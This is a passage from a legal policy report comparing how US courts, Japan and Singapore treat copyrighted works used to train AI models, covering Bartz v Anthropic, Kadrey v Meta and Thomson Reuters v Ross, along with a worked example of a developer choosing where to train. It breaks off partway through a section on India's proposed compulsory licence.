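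Judges usually give most weight to the first and fourth factors. The first depends largely on whether the use is transformative, meaning it has a different purpose or character from the original. Developers cite the Google Books case, in which an appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan millions of library books because it used them to build a search tool that showed only short extracts. Rights holders cite a 2023 Supreme Court ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed to a magazine a portrait of the musician Prince that Warhol had based on a photograph. Photographers also license their pictures to magazines, so the portrait served the same purpose as the photograph, and the court held that a commercial use of that kind needs a stronger justification.

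The fourth factor is partly circular. A developer that trains without a licence deprives the owner of a fee only if the law requires a licence, which depends on whether training is fair use. Courts try to avoid this circularity by counting only licensing markets that already exist or are likely to develop. Each deal between an AI company and a publisher therefore gives rights holders more evidence that such a market exists.

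### Bartz v Anthropic

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for copying their books while it developed its Claude models. *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic built a permanent library. The company first downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Engineers chose books from the library for training.

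Judge William Alsup treated the training, the scanning and the pirate downloads as separate uses. He found the training highly transformative and compared it to a person reading books to learn to write. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users infringing copies of their books, and he said the case would have been different if they had. They argued that Claude would produce a flood of competing books, but Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would also create competition, and that copyright does not protect authors from such competition. He also held that authors had no right to a market in training licences.

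The scanning was fair for a narrower reason. ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright* explains that each digital copy replaced a printed one that Anthropic had bought. The company destroyed the originals and did not share the scans, so the number of copies in circulation did not grow.

Anthropic argued that later training on the pirated books justified downloading them. Alsup disagreed, because the company had kept the books for general use whether or not it ever trained on them, and each download replaced a possible sale. He doubted that any developer could justify taking a book from a pirate site when it could have bought a copy. He ordered a trial on the pirated library. The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* described the ruling as a whole as mixed.

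Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) reports that the court found the training to be fair use but not the building of the pirated library. This fits the ruling better than the narrower summary in Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, which describes it as approving training on lawfully acquired books. Each plaintiff had at least two books among the pirated files, according to Law360, and Alsup approved the training copies without excluding those that came from pirate sites. On his reasoning, a developer can be liable for downloading a pirated book and still be free to keep the model trained on it.

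### Anthropic's settlement

Anthropic settled before the trial. Alsup had allowed the authors to bring a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position, and US law lets a court award damages for each infringed work without proof of loss. These damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 a work, but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For about half a million works, the total could have been between $375 million and $75 billion.

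In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, and a federal court approved the settlement on 22 July 2026. *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row* (Koopman, 2026) put the payment at roughly $3,000 a title before legal fees, four times the statutory minimum. Bloomsbury, the British publisher, had more than 14,000 titles on the settlement list and expected to share the money equally with their authors. At $3,000 each, those titles would bring in about $42 million before fees.

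Only books registered with the US Copyright Office by certain deadlines qualified. This excluded many of the works Anthropic had downloaded, including books by British authors that their publishers had never registered in the United States. Anthropic also agreed to destroy its pirated files. The deal covers Anthropic's past conduct with pirated books. It does not license future training or release Anthropic from claims over what its models produce.

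British publishers used the settlement to press ministers for stronger rules, but a settlement is a contract and sets no precedent. A judge who approves one for a class decides whether it treats the members fairly, not whether either side was right about the law. The $3,000 is also a poor guide to the price of a training licence, because Anthropic paid it to avoid a trial over piracy. A lawful copy of most of these books would have cost a tiny fraction of that.

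Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, told Koopman that training on books is fair use and that this "remains the law today". No higher court had overturned Alsup's ruling, but a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even on the same court, and one of them had already criticised his reasoning.

### Kadrey v Meta and market dilution

Judge Vince Chhabria of the same San Francisco court ruled two days after Alsup. Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate sites to train its Llama models. Like Alsup, Chhabria found the training highly transformative and ruled for the developer. But he thought Alsup had paid too little attention to market harm, which he considered the most important factor, and he examined three forms of it.

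The authors first argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but even prompts designed to extract the text produced no more than 50 words from any book. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training, but Chhabria rejected this argument as circular.

Chhabria was much more interested in a third argument, which the authors had barely made. A model can help people produce huge numbers of novels, songs or articles very cheaply. If buyers choose some of these over the originals, authors lose income even though none of the new works copies theirs. He called this market dilution and expected authors to win many cases with it. He thought the risk would vary with the type of work, and that AI-written romance or spy novels might harm little-known writers more than famous ones.

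The usual objection, which underlies Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, is that copyright restricts copying, and a new thriller that copies nobody's expression is competition that the law is supposed to encourage. Chhabria answered that a teacher cannot enable one pupil to produce countless books in almost no time. The wording of section 107 gives him some support, since it refers to the effect of "the use" on the market and does not require the harm to come from copies.

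Dilution may be hard to prove. An author would need to show that sales fell because of AI-written books, and that a particular model contributed. The developer could then argue that a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books would have done as much damage. The authors suing Meta had no meaningful evidence on any of this, while Meta's expert found no effect on their sales.

Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta but warned others against relying on the result. He wrote that these authors had "made the wrong arguments", and his decision bound only those 13 because they had not sued on behalf of a class. Unlike Alsup, he treated the pirated downloads as a step in the training and judged them by the training's purpose. He left open a claim that Meta had passed parts of books to other users of the file-sharing network.

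### Thomson Reuters v Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a rival service that answered questions in ordinary English. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the appeals court's opinion, describes how Ross trained its software. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, labelled by how well they answered it. The contractor's writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes. The software learned from the memos to pick out relevant passages from about ten million judgments, which are free of copyright, and it never showed a headnote to a user.

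In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas declined to decide the fair use question before trial (*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, 2025). He changed his mind in February 2025, ruling in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, this was the first time a US court had reached a conclusion on fair use and AI training data. Ballard Spahr (2025) quotes his view that harm to "a potential market for AI training data is enough" under the fourth fair use factor. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both later refused to count lost training licences as market harm.

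The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the result on 29 September 2026. It was the first US appeals court to rule on AI training, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported. Ross had stressed that it used the headnotes only in training. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but Westlaw and Ross both used headnotes to help people find relevant law. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the use was "minimally transformative at best".

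Ross relied on the Google Books ruling and on older cases that let software companies copy a rival's program to make their own products compatible with it. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains why neither helped. Google's search tool had a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, whereas Ross hoped to replace Westlaw and won over some of its customers. The software companies had to copy to reach parts of a program that copyright does not protect. Ross could have written its questions from the judgments but chose the headnotes because they were quicker to use, and the court wrote that ease, unlike necessity, "is not a justification for copying."

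Ross also pointed out that it had used less than a tenth of a percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. Bibas had found that the third factor, the amount used, favored Ross. The appeals court disagreed because Ross took more than it needed and each headnote is a complete work. Ross's conduct did not help its case either. Brinsa notes that the company had tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after being told that this broke the rules.

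### How far does the Ross ruling reach?

Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross's system "was not a generative AI", because it returned existing passages and created no new expression. She described the dispute as an ordinary copyright case. Even so, lawyers expected her reasoning to be tested almost immediately in the pending AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for rights holders.

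Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the decision on both originality and fair use. The group, which supports wide access to knowledge, argued that the court had misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. A sentence or two can state a point of law accurately in only a few ways, so the criticism has some force for the plainest headnotes. It would help few defendants sued by novelists, because a novel could have been worded differently.

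For a chatbot, the answer may depend on how broadly a judge defines its purpose. A newspaper could argue that a model which summarises the day's events serves the same purpose as its articles, just as Ross served the same purpose as Westlaw. The developer would reply that the same model also writes code and translates letters, and that nobody can learn how people write without copying their writing, whereas Ross had ten million free judgments. The second argument is good but incomplete, because developers can buy licences or use older books, and a court might decide that they copied the rest for convenience.

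The ruling is a more direct threat to specialised products. A startup that fine-tunes a model on a competitor's editorial material to sell to the same customers would closely resemble Ross, even if its product generated new sentences. The same risk applies to British firms that fine-tune in the United States.

In April 2026, the same appeals court had sided with a defendant, refusing to block UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes online, and finding its use of copyrighted technical standards transformative. In *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, Robertson (2026) wrote that the decision could help AI developers but might not be easy to apply to them.

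The table shows which side each factor favoured in the three AI cases.

| Use | Purpose | Nature of work | Amount | Market | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: training on books | Developer | Owner | Developer | Developer | Yes |
| Anthropic: scanning purchased books | Developer | Owner, slightly | Developer | Neutral | Yes |
| Anthropic: keeping pirated books | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner | No |
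| Meta: training on books | Developer | Owner | Developer | Developer, for lack of evidence | Yes |
| Ross: training on headnotes (appeal) | Owner | Developer, slightly | Owner | Owner | No |

The side that prevailed on the purpose of the use won every time, and the nature of the copyrighted work never decided the outcome. The results are easier to reconcile than they look because the judges applied the same test to very different products. But the judges do disagree about market dilution, lost licence fees and pirated sources, and only higher courts or Congress can resolve those disagreements. The Third Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California or New York, where rights holders have brought most of the important cases against AI companies.

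### The Copyright Office, the White House and Congress

The US government has no single position on whether AI training is fair use. The Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress, released a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training on 9 May 2025. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. Research that produced no competing content was likely to qualify. A company that used vast numbers of works commercially to make content that competed with them was unlikely to qualify, especially if it had obtained the works illegally.

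The Copyright Office also supported the market dilution theory, six weeks before Chhabria did, but acknowledged that it was new to the courts. It thought that knowingly using pirated works should count against a developer but not decide the case on its own. It saw no need for new legislation yet and wanted to give the licensing market time to develop. The White House dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report appeared, and she challenged the dismissal in court. Judges may find the report persuasive but do not have to follow it.

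President Trump sided with AI developers at the launch of his AI plan in July 2025, saying they could not be expected to pay for every article or book a model learns from. In legislative recommendations published in March 2026, the White House said it believed that training on copyright works was lawful. It acknowledged the opposing arguments and asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. It also suggested that Congress could let rights holders negotiate licences together without breaking competition law.

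Later in 2026 the Justice Department backed OpenAI's fair use defence in a New York court. Ross drew the Third Circuit's attention to a statement from the department, and Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reported the publisher's reply that the statement did not support Ross's case. Ross lost a few weeks later. The judges did not need to consider the government's view of generative AI, so their ruling does not mean they rejected it, but it shows that support from the executive is not enough to win a copyright case.

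Members of Congress have proposed several bills. One, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let people sue companies that train AI on their work without consent. Another, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners demand a developer's training records. By early December 2026 there was no sign that Congress had passed either bill or planned to write an exception for developers. The White House has asked Congress to leave the matter to judges, which makes it easier for Congress not to act.

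### The cases that could settle more

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its case now runs alongside those of other publishers and authors. It alleges that ChatGPT reproduced articles almost word for word and gave readers a substitute for its website. The plaintiffs in Bartz and Kadrey failed to show either kind of harm. Any appeal would go to the court that decided Google Books, and that court's view of AI training would carry weight across the country.

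Other claimants have sued over material that is easier to compare with a model's output. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters, and music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics. Getty Images has sued Stability AI in California, where it can pursue the training claim it had to drop in London.

These cases could produce different answers for different media without contradicting each other. A judge might find that a chatbot trained on thousands of subjects does little harm to the market for a history book, but that a music generator does great harm to the market for recordings of background music. Settlements may keep the hardest questions from reaching appeals courts, since a developer with enough money can pay the claimants most likely to win.

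### If the example developer trains in the United States

If the London company rented computers in California and did all its collecting and training there, it would have a reasonable fair use defence for the 10 million web pages, at least if its model did not reproduce them. The 3 million refusals would matter less than in Dublin, because section 107 contains no opt-out. In a case brought by the publisher Ziff Davis, a New York judge held that robots.txt is a request and not a technical lock. The company could still be liable for getting around a paywall or breaking a contract, and website owners would present the refusals as evidence that they wanted to sell licences.

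The company should ship the 20,000 printed books to California, scan them there and destroy the paper, as Anthropic did. If it kept the books as well as the scans, it would have two copies after paying for one and could not rely on Alsup's reasoning that the scan replaced the printed copy.

The 50,000 pirated books could ruin the company. It would probably be liable under Alsup's approach, although it might persuade a judge who agreed with Chhabria that the downloads were part of a fair use. The amount it would owe depends heavily on whether the books were registered in the United States. An owner can normally claim statutory damages only if the work was registered there before the infringement began or within three months of publication. British authors can sue in the United States without registering, but they would have to prove their losses or the company's profits, which might amount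 to little more than the price of a book.

The next table assumes that every title counts as one work, that the company loses on all of them and that nobody receives more than the rate shown.

| Share of the books registered in time | Works | At the $750 minimum | At the settlement's $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | $37.5 million | $150 million |
| Half | 25,000 | $18.75 million | $75 million |
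| 7% | 3,500 | $2.6 million | $10.5 million |

The bottom row is based on Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which pays $3,000 each for about 500,000 works, or roughly 7% of the seven million files the company downloaded. Many of those files were duplicates, so the share would probably be higher for 50,000 separate titles. A court could also award far more than the minimum, up to $7.5 billion if all 50,000 books qualified and the judge or jury found the infringement wilful.

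Buying the books at $15 each would have cost $750,000, a fiftieth of the minimum award if all were registered, and the company could then have scanned them as Anthropic did. American law is therefore permissive towards developers that buy one copy of each book, but the damages for taking books without paying could be ruinous.

Without the pirated books, the company could train on about 10.02 million works in California without a licence, compared with at most 7.02 million in Dublin and very few in London. But in California fair use would be only a defence, and the company might have to pay lawyers for years to find out whether it worked. Anthropic and Meta could afford that. Ross, which Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, closed its service the following year and blamed the cost of the case. The appeals court ruled more than five years after the closure.

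## How broad are the training exceptions in Japan and Singapore?

Japan and Singapore, unlike the United States, have specific exceptions that cover commercial training, and neither gives rights holders a general opt-out. Japan's exception has fewer conditions, but a court can withhold it if the use harms the copyright owner too much. Singapore's exception has stricter conditions but no such general safeguard.

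### Use without enjoyment

In 2009, Japan became the first country with a TDM exception. Its parliament widened the exception in 2018, and the present version, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, took effect on 1 January 2019. In *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*, Ueno calls the country a "Paradise for Machine learning". He is a law professor at Waseda University in Tokyo and helped write the official guidance on how Article 30-4 applies to AI.

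Article 30-4 lets anyone use a work in any way, as far as necessary, as long as they do not aim to enjoy the "thoughts or sentiments expressed" in it or to let others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as one example. The theory is that people pay for a novel to enjoy reading it, so a use that gives nobody this enjoyment does not normally reduce the author's sales. For example, an engineer may copy a painting to test a new printer, and a developer may copy it to train a model.

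A developer loses the exception if any of its purposes is enjoyment of the copied work. It may still build an image generator for people's amusement, because the restriction concerns enjoyment of the pictures it copied, not the new ones the model produces.

Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that the exception covers commercial use and does not require lawful access to the work. The words "in any way" can also cover giving copies to others. A Japanese company could therefore compile a dataset of photographs and pass the files to other developers for training, which the EU exceptions do not allow.

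The main limit on Japan's exception is that it does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", considering the nature and purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use. This proviso resembles the last part of the three-step test. In the EU, the Advocate General saw no reason to narrow the mining exception by applying that test again, but in Japan a developer has to satisfy the proviso every time it uses a work.

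A subcommittee advising Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, published guidance on both limits on 15 March 2024, after receiving almost 25,000 public comments on a draft. The guidance does not bind the courts. The full Japanese text is on the prime minister's office website.

### Imitating one creator

Copyright does not protect style, so a model that generates images in an artist's style without copying any of her pictures does not infringe her copyright. The subcommittee accepted this but warned that a few works by one person may share creative expression as well as a style, for instance if the same cartoon character appears in all of them. A developer that fine-tunes a model on such works in order to reproduce that expression has an enjoyment purpose and needs a licence. The clearest case is deliberate overfitting, in which a developer trains a model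 to reproduce its training examples.

A developer's purpose is hard to prove. The subcommittee thought that close copies in a model's output might be evidence of it if they appeared "remarkably frequently", but that an occasional one usually would not be. Ueno had asked for stronger wording than "frequently" because he feared that developers would otherwise think they had to prevent frequent copies to keep the exception. Copies that users deliberately provoke do not count against the developer.

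The members disagreed about whether the proviso applies when an artist loses commissions to a model that imitates only her style. The prevailing view was that it does not, because copyright does not protect her from this loss, but several members thought it might. Judge Chhabria made a similar argument in California when he wrote that a flood of competing works could count as market harm.

Ueno agrees with the majority. He argues that the minority's view would also threaten reverse engineering, in which a programmer copies a rival's software to learn its unprotected methods and may then win some of the rival's customers. This is a good reason for caution, but a judge could reasonably agree with the minority, because the proviso protects the owner's "interests" and does not require the output to infringe copyright.

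### Retrieval systems

A chatbot that searches documents before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, usually relies on a searchable copy of them. Under the guidance, whether making that copy is legal depends on what the operator wants the answers to contain. Article 30-4 may cover a database of news articles if the chatbot only extracts facts from them, but it does not apply if the operator wants the chatbot to repeat the journalists' wording. The UK government did not make this distinction when it wrote that the Japanese exception would not apply to retrieval-augmented generation.

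An operator that wants to show some of a work's wording may be able to use Article 47-5, which allows minor use of a work alongside a computerised search or analysis. A plagiarism checker, for example, may display the lines of a book that match a student's essay. The operator needs a licence if it shows more than a minor part or if its main purpose is to supply the passages.

Article 47-5 also has something close to an opt-out. The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association's *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025) explains that, under the article's enforcement regulations, the exception for minor use does not apply if the website has prohibited collection through robots.txt or similar means. A Japanese newspaper can therefore use robots.txt to keep extracts from its articles out of a chatbot's answers, but usually cannot use it to stop a developer from training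 on the articles.

### Databases for sale and robots.txt

The least disputed example of unreasonable prejudice is a developer copying, without paying, a database that its owner sells for data analysis, because the developer takes the product the owner is trying to sell.

The subcommittee extended the example to websites. Suppose a newspaper lets people read its articles for free but sells developers an organised feed of them for data mining. A developer that copies the free pages to avoid paying for the feed may lose the exception if the material it collects reproduces a creative part of the newspaper's database.

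The March 2026 report covers robots.txt in a single sentence. The UK government wrote that Japan's exception would not cover material "restricted using technical measures including solutions such as Robots Exclusion Protocol", which is the formal name for robots.txt. The Japanese text on the Kantei website is much narrower. The subcommittee wrote that an owner's objection does not switch off the exception by itself. It thought a technical measure could matter if:

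1. a website uses robots.txt, a password or a similar measure to prevent copying for AI training;
2. this and other facts, such as the owner's past sales or licences, suggest that the owner plans to sell a database of the site's content for analysis;
3. a developer gets around the measure and collects a large amount of the content, thereby reproducing the database.

Even then, the subcommittee said only that the developer may lose the exception, and only in relation to the database. Ueno, who pressed for that qualification, explains that the newspaper could sue over its database but not over the individual articles. The newspaper would also have to show that it had been creative in selecting or arranging the contents, and that the developer's collection shared that creativity. Some members thought even this rule went too far.

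The rule therefore does not help a novelist who blocks AI crawlers from her website unless she also plans to sell a database. The British summary makes Japanese law look much closer to the EU's opt-out than it is.

The agency has caused some confusion too. Its checklist for developers and rights holders, *AIと著作権に関するチェックリスト＆ガイダンス* (2024), tells rights holders they can legally prevent unauthorised training by selling a collection of their works as a dataset. Ueno objected that this could mislead them, because they still could not use the copyright in each individual work to stop the training.

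### Pirated sources

Article 30-4 does not require a lawful source. The subcommittee accepted that a developer often cannot tell whether somebody has posted a picture online without permission. But it wrote that developers should strictly avoid collecting data from websites they know host pirated copies.

It did not say that a developer who ignores this advice automatically loses the exception. The main consequence is that a court would be more likely to hold that developer responsible if its model produced infringing output. A footnote in the Kantei text records an opinion that knowingly training on pirated copies makes unreasonable prejudice more likely. In California, by contrast, Judge Alsup held that Anthropic's pirate downloads were not fair use, whatever its model produced afterwards.

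If training does infringe copyright, the owner can claim damages and may be able to have the work removed from a dataset that the developer is likely to use again. The subcommittee did not expect courts to order the model destroyed in most cases, because a model is not usually a copy of the works it was trained on. It thought a court might order this if the model was highly likely to produce something similar to those works.

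### The newspapers' suits against Perplexity

Japanese courts have not yet settled most of these points. The best-known cases are against Perplexity, an American company whose search service answers questions with summaries of web pages. The Yomiuri newspaper group sued it in the Tokyo District Court on 7 August 2025 for about ¥2.17 billion. The group alleged that Perplexity had used more than 100,000 articles, according to The Star's *Yomiuri sues US AI startup over use of articles* (2025).

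Two more newspaper publishers, Nikkei and Asahi, sued Perplexity on 26 August 2025. Each asked for ¥2.2 billion (about $15 million), according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Japan News Outlets Sue Perplexity for Copyright Breach* (2025). They say Perplexity copied and stored their articles, ignored robots.txt and attributed inaccurate summaries to them. Perplexity disputes the claims, according to the OECD's *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* lists the case as ongoing. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a judgment in any of the cases.

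The suits mainly concern retrieval, so Article 47-5 may matter more than the general exception for training. If the newspapers prove that Perplexity collected articles despite a ban in robots.txt, it cannot rely on Article 47-5's exception for minor use. Perplexity could still argue that its answers give only facts and that Article 30-4 covers the copies it needed to extract them.

A victory for the newspapers would not show that Japan forbids training on news articles, and it would have little direct effect elsewhere. News Corp has made similar claims against Perplexity in New York, but judges will assess the American and Japanese cases under different copyright laws (Fortune, 2025).

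Another Japanese dispute concerned who may copy AI-generated pictures and did not test the training exception. Investigators treated some of the pictures as copyright works, apparently for the first time, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). No Japanese court had yet done so.

### Will Japan change its law?

In June 2025 the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association called on AI companies to obtain permission before training on news. It complained that some companies ignored robots.txt and others hid the names of their crawlers, which websites need in order to block them individually. It wanted the government to make everyone who collects data disclose these names. It also wanted a standard way for websites to refuse AI crawlers while still appearing in search results.

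In November 2025 a Japanese government panel on intellectual property in the age of AI, AI時代の知的財産権検討会 (2025), discussed voluntary transparency guidelines. One member suggested also amending the law to make developers respect paywalls and robots.txt when they collect training data, much as search engines already must. This would give Japan a limited opt-out from training. The same member wanted the panel to examine training on pirated copies. The panel also heard a concern that Japanese companies would follow the guidelines while the largest platforms ignored them or merely explained why they had not complied.

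By the panel's meeting on 21 April 2026, officials had drafted a "Principle Code" with examples of what companies should disclose, and had collected public comments on it, including from the newspaper association and a group of software companies (AI時代の知的財産権検討会, 2026). A voluntary code could make it easier to find out what a developer had copied, but it could not narrow Article 30-4, and only parliament could add the opt-out.

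Compulsory payment looks less likely. The subcommittee that wrote Japan's 2024 guidance found a levy hard to justify within copyright law, because Article 30-4 rests on the idea that data analysis does not normally harm copyright owners. The subcommittee was more open to encouraging payment through the market.

### Singapore's exception

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for "computational data analysis". Section 243 defines this broadly to include using a program to identify, extract and analyse information from a work, and using the work as an example to improve how a program handles that type of data. The Act gives the example of using images to train a program to recognise images.

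Training a chatbot on novels fits this definition fairly well, because each novel is an example of text that improves how the program handles text. A rights holder could object that recognising a picture is very different from generating one that competes with it, but the definition is not limited to recognition. The UK government also reads the exception as covering machine learning for both commercial and non-commercial purposes.

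Section 244 sets the conditions. A developer may make a copy and keep it if:

- it makes the copy for computational data analysis, or to prepare the work for such analysis, and uses it for nothing else;
- it supplies the copy to other people only so that they can verify the results or take part in related collaborative research or study;
- it has lawful access to the material it copies;
- that material is not an infringing copy or, if it is, the developer does not know this.

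A developer that takes material from a flagrantly infringing website can rely on ignorance only if it shows that it did not know, and could not reasonably have known, what kind of site it was using. The exception therefore protects a company that unknowingly collects a stolen photograph from a blog, but not one that downloads novels from a notorious pirate library. The government can also allow the use of infringing copies for particular purposes by regulation.

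A developer has lawful access if it pays for a subscription, but not if it gets around a paywall. Section 187 voids any contract term that excludes or restricts the exception, so a publisher may charge people to read its journals but cannot forbid subscribers to mine them. It can still enforce terms that do not restrict mining, such as a ban on sharing passwords. It is less clear whether it can enforce a ban on all automated downloading, which might protect a website's servers but would also make mining impractical.

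The Act does not mention robots.txt. A developer that ignores the file probably still has lawful access to an open page, because the file is not a paywall and a request in it is not usually a contract.

By early December 2026 there was no sign of a Singapore judgment on section 244. An important question for a court would be whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. If the judges agreed with the Munich court that it does, a developer that let customers download the model might be supplying them with that copy, which section 244 forbids. A developer that failed one of section 244's conditions could still try Singapore's separate fair use defence, but would then face much of the uncertainty that developers face in the United States.

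### The two laws compared

| | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial training | Allowed | Allowed |
| Opt-out from training | None, although robots.txt may help to protect a database intended for sale | None |
| Contracts that forbid mining | Disputed | Void |
| Lawful access | Not required | Required |
| Pirated sources | Not expressly excluded, but knowing use adds to the legal risk | Excluded if the developer knows, or should know that the website is flagrantly infringing |
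| Sharing the dataset | Allowed if nobody uses it for enjoyment | Only to verify results or for collaborative research or study |
| Harm to the owner's market | Can remove the exception | Not a separate condition |
| Output that copies a work | Not covered, except for minor use in search and analysis services | Not covered |

Japanese lawyers disagree about whether a website's terms of use can forbid copying that Article 30-4 allows. They call this the "override problem", according to Chambers' *Some Legal Issues Concerning the Use of Copyrighted Works*. If so, a Japanese publisher could use its terms to block some of the copying that it cannot block through an opt-out, at least by developers that had agreed to them. Singapore's parliament decided that contracts cannot override its exception.

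In both countries, permission to train a model does not include permission to produce copies with the model. Under the Japanese guidance, a user may infringe copyright by generating a picture that closely resembles one in the training data, even without knowing that the original exists. This is because the subcommittee would normally presume that the model drew on the original. The user could rebut this presumption by showing that technical safeguards prevent the model from reproducing the works it learned from. The developer may also be liable if its model often produces infringing copies.

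Developers have more freedom in Japan over where they get their data and whom they share it with, but more certainty in Singapore, where a court cannot refuse the exception merely because training has harmed the market for a work. A company that wanted to sell datasets would probably prefer Japan. Singapore might feel safer to a company that planned to compete directly with the works it trained on.

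### Why Britain used Singapore as its model

Option 2 in the British consultation was a broad exception with no opt-out. The consultation cited the United States, Japan and Singapore as examples but did not define the exception in detail. For the impact assessment it published in March 2026, the UK government therefore assumed an exception like Singapore's, which would require lawful access.

It rejected the Japanese and American models because it could not tell how much training they allowed. The Japanese exception depends on the meaning of "unreasonable prejudice", and American fair use was the subject of dozens of lawsuits. Both laws also make a developer's rights depend partly on harm to the copyright owner's market. The assessment was meant to estimate this harm, so officials would have needed the estimate before they could decide what the exception covered.

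The choice was sensible, but it affects how to read the results. A British exception with a Japanese-style proviso would probably have helped AI developers less, and cost creators less, than the version the government assessed. Singapore's rule looks clear partly because nobody seems to have tested it in court. Britain could have copied Singapore's wording and still faced years of litigation over works that models memorise and output that competes with those works.

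The UK government left open whether option 2 would cover content behind paywalls, and warned that including it would make licences for that content less valuable. Singapore's law lets paying subscribers mine such content whatever their contracts say. If Britain had adopted the same rule, a publisher could have raised its subscription price to reflect the value of mining, but it could not have sold reading rights alone and charged extra for AI training. British law already overrides contracts in this way for non-commercial research, so the change would have extended an existing principle to businesses.

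### If the example developer trains in Tokyo or Singapore

If the London company rented computers in Tokyo and repeated its collecting and training there, it could probably use nearly all of the 10 million web pages. The 3 million machine-readable refusals do not by themselves make Article 30-4 inapplicable. The company would need to be more careful with websites that block AI crawlers and whose owners sell databases or license their content. Copying a few pages from such a site would carry little risk, but copying most of a newspaper's archive might reproduce its database.

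The company could also scan the 20,000 printed books in Japan. It would not have to destroy the paper copies afterwards, as Anthropic did in California. Japan has no lawful-access condition, so the exception would apply whether or not the company had bought the books.

The 50,000 pirated books are the hardest to assess. Article 30-4 does not expressly exclude them, so the company might be able to train on all 10.07 million works. But the company knows they came from a pirate site, and a court might decide that taking books it could have bought unreasonably prejudices the copyright owners. If the model later reproduced a passage from one of them, the company's knowledge of their source would count against it. A cautious company would leave them out and train on about 10.02 million works.

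In Singapore the company would have to leave them out. It could use the open web pages, including those with refusals, as long as it did not bypass paywalls. Terms that only forbid mining would be void. It should ship the printed books to Singapore and scan them there, because a court might treat the company's London scans as infringing copies, and the company knows how it made them. This gives about 10.02 million works, the same as in California and up to 3 million more than in Dublin.

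The company would also be allowed to share copies of its Singapore dataset only for verifying results or collaborating on research. Sending the files to an outside firm for cleaning could break that limit. In Tokyo, the company could send the files to that firm or even sell them to another developer for training.

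## What have India, South Korea, China and Hong Kong chosen?

Japan and Singapore let developers train on most works without paying, but other Asian governments have chosen different rules. India has proposed a compulsory licence, for which developers would pay a share of their revenue. South Korea relies on fair use. China requires developers to use lawful sources of training data but has no copyright exception for training. Hong Kong plans an exception that copyright owners could opt out of.

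### India's compulsory licence

In February 2024 India's commerce ministry considered existing copyright law adequate, according to the critique *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*. In its view, AI developers would need permission for commercial uses not covered by the fair dealing exceptions. In April 2025 the ministry's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) set up a committee to reconsider the question. Most of the technology companies it consulted wanted a broad exception, while all the content companies wanted voluntary licensing.

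The committee recommended neither. Its working paper, DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), published on 8 December, proposes a mandatory blanket licence. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed and would pay its owner a royalty set by the state. Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) called this probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to set up a payment system for AI training.

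Developers could not use the licence to get around a paywall or a technological protection measure. But once they had paid for a newspaper subscription, they could train on the articles without asking the publisher.

Owners could not refuse. The committee gave several reasons:

- a developer cannot negotiate with what may be a billion owners, and a few of them could hold out for high fees;
- established companies already have their data, so a licensing requirement would fall hardest on newcomers;
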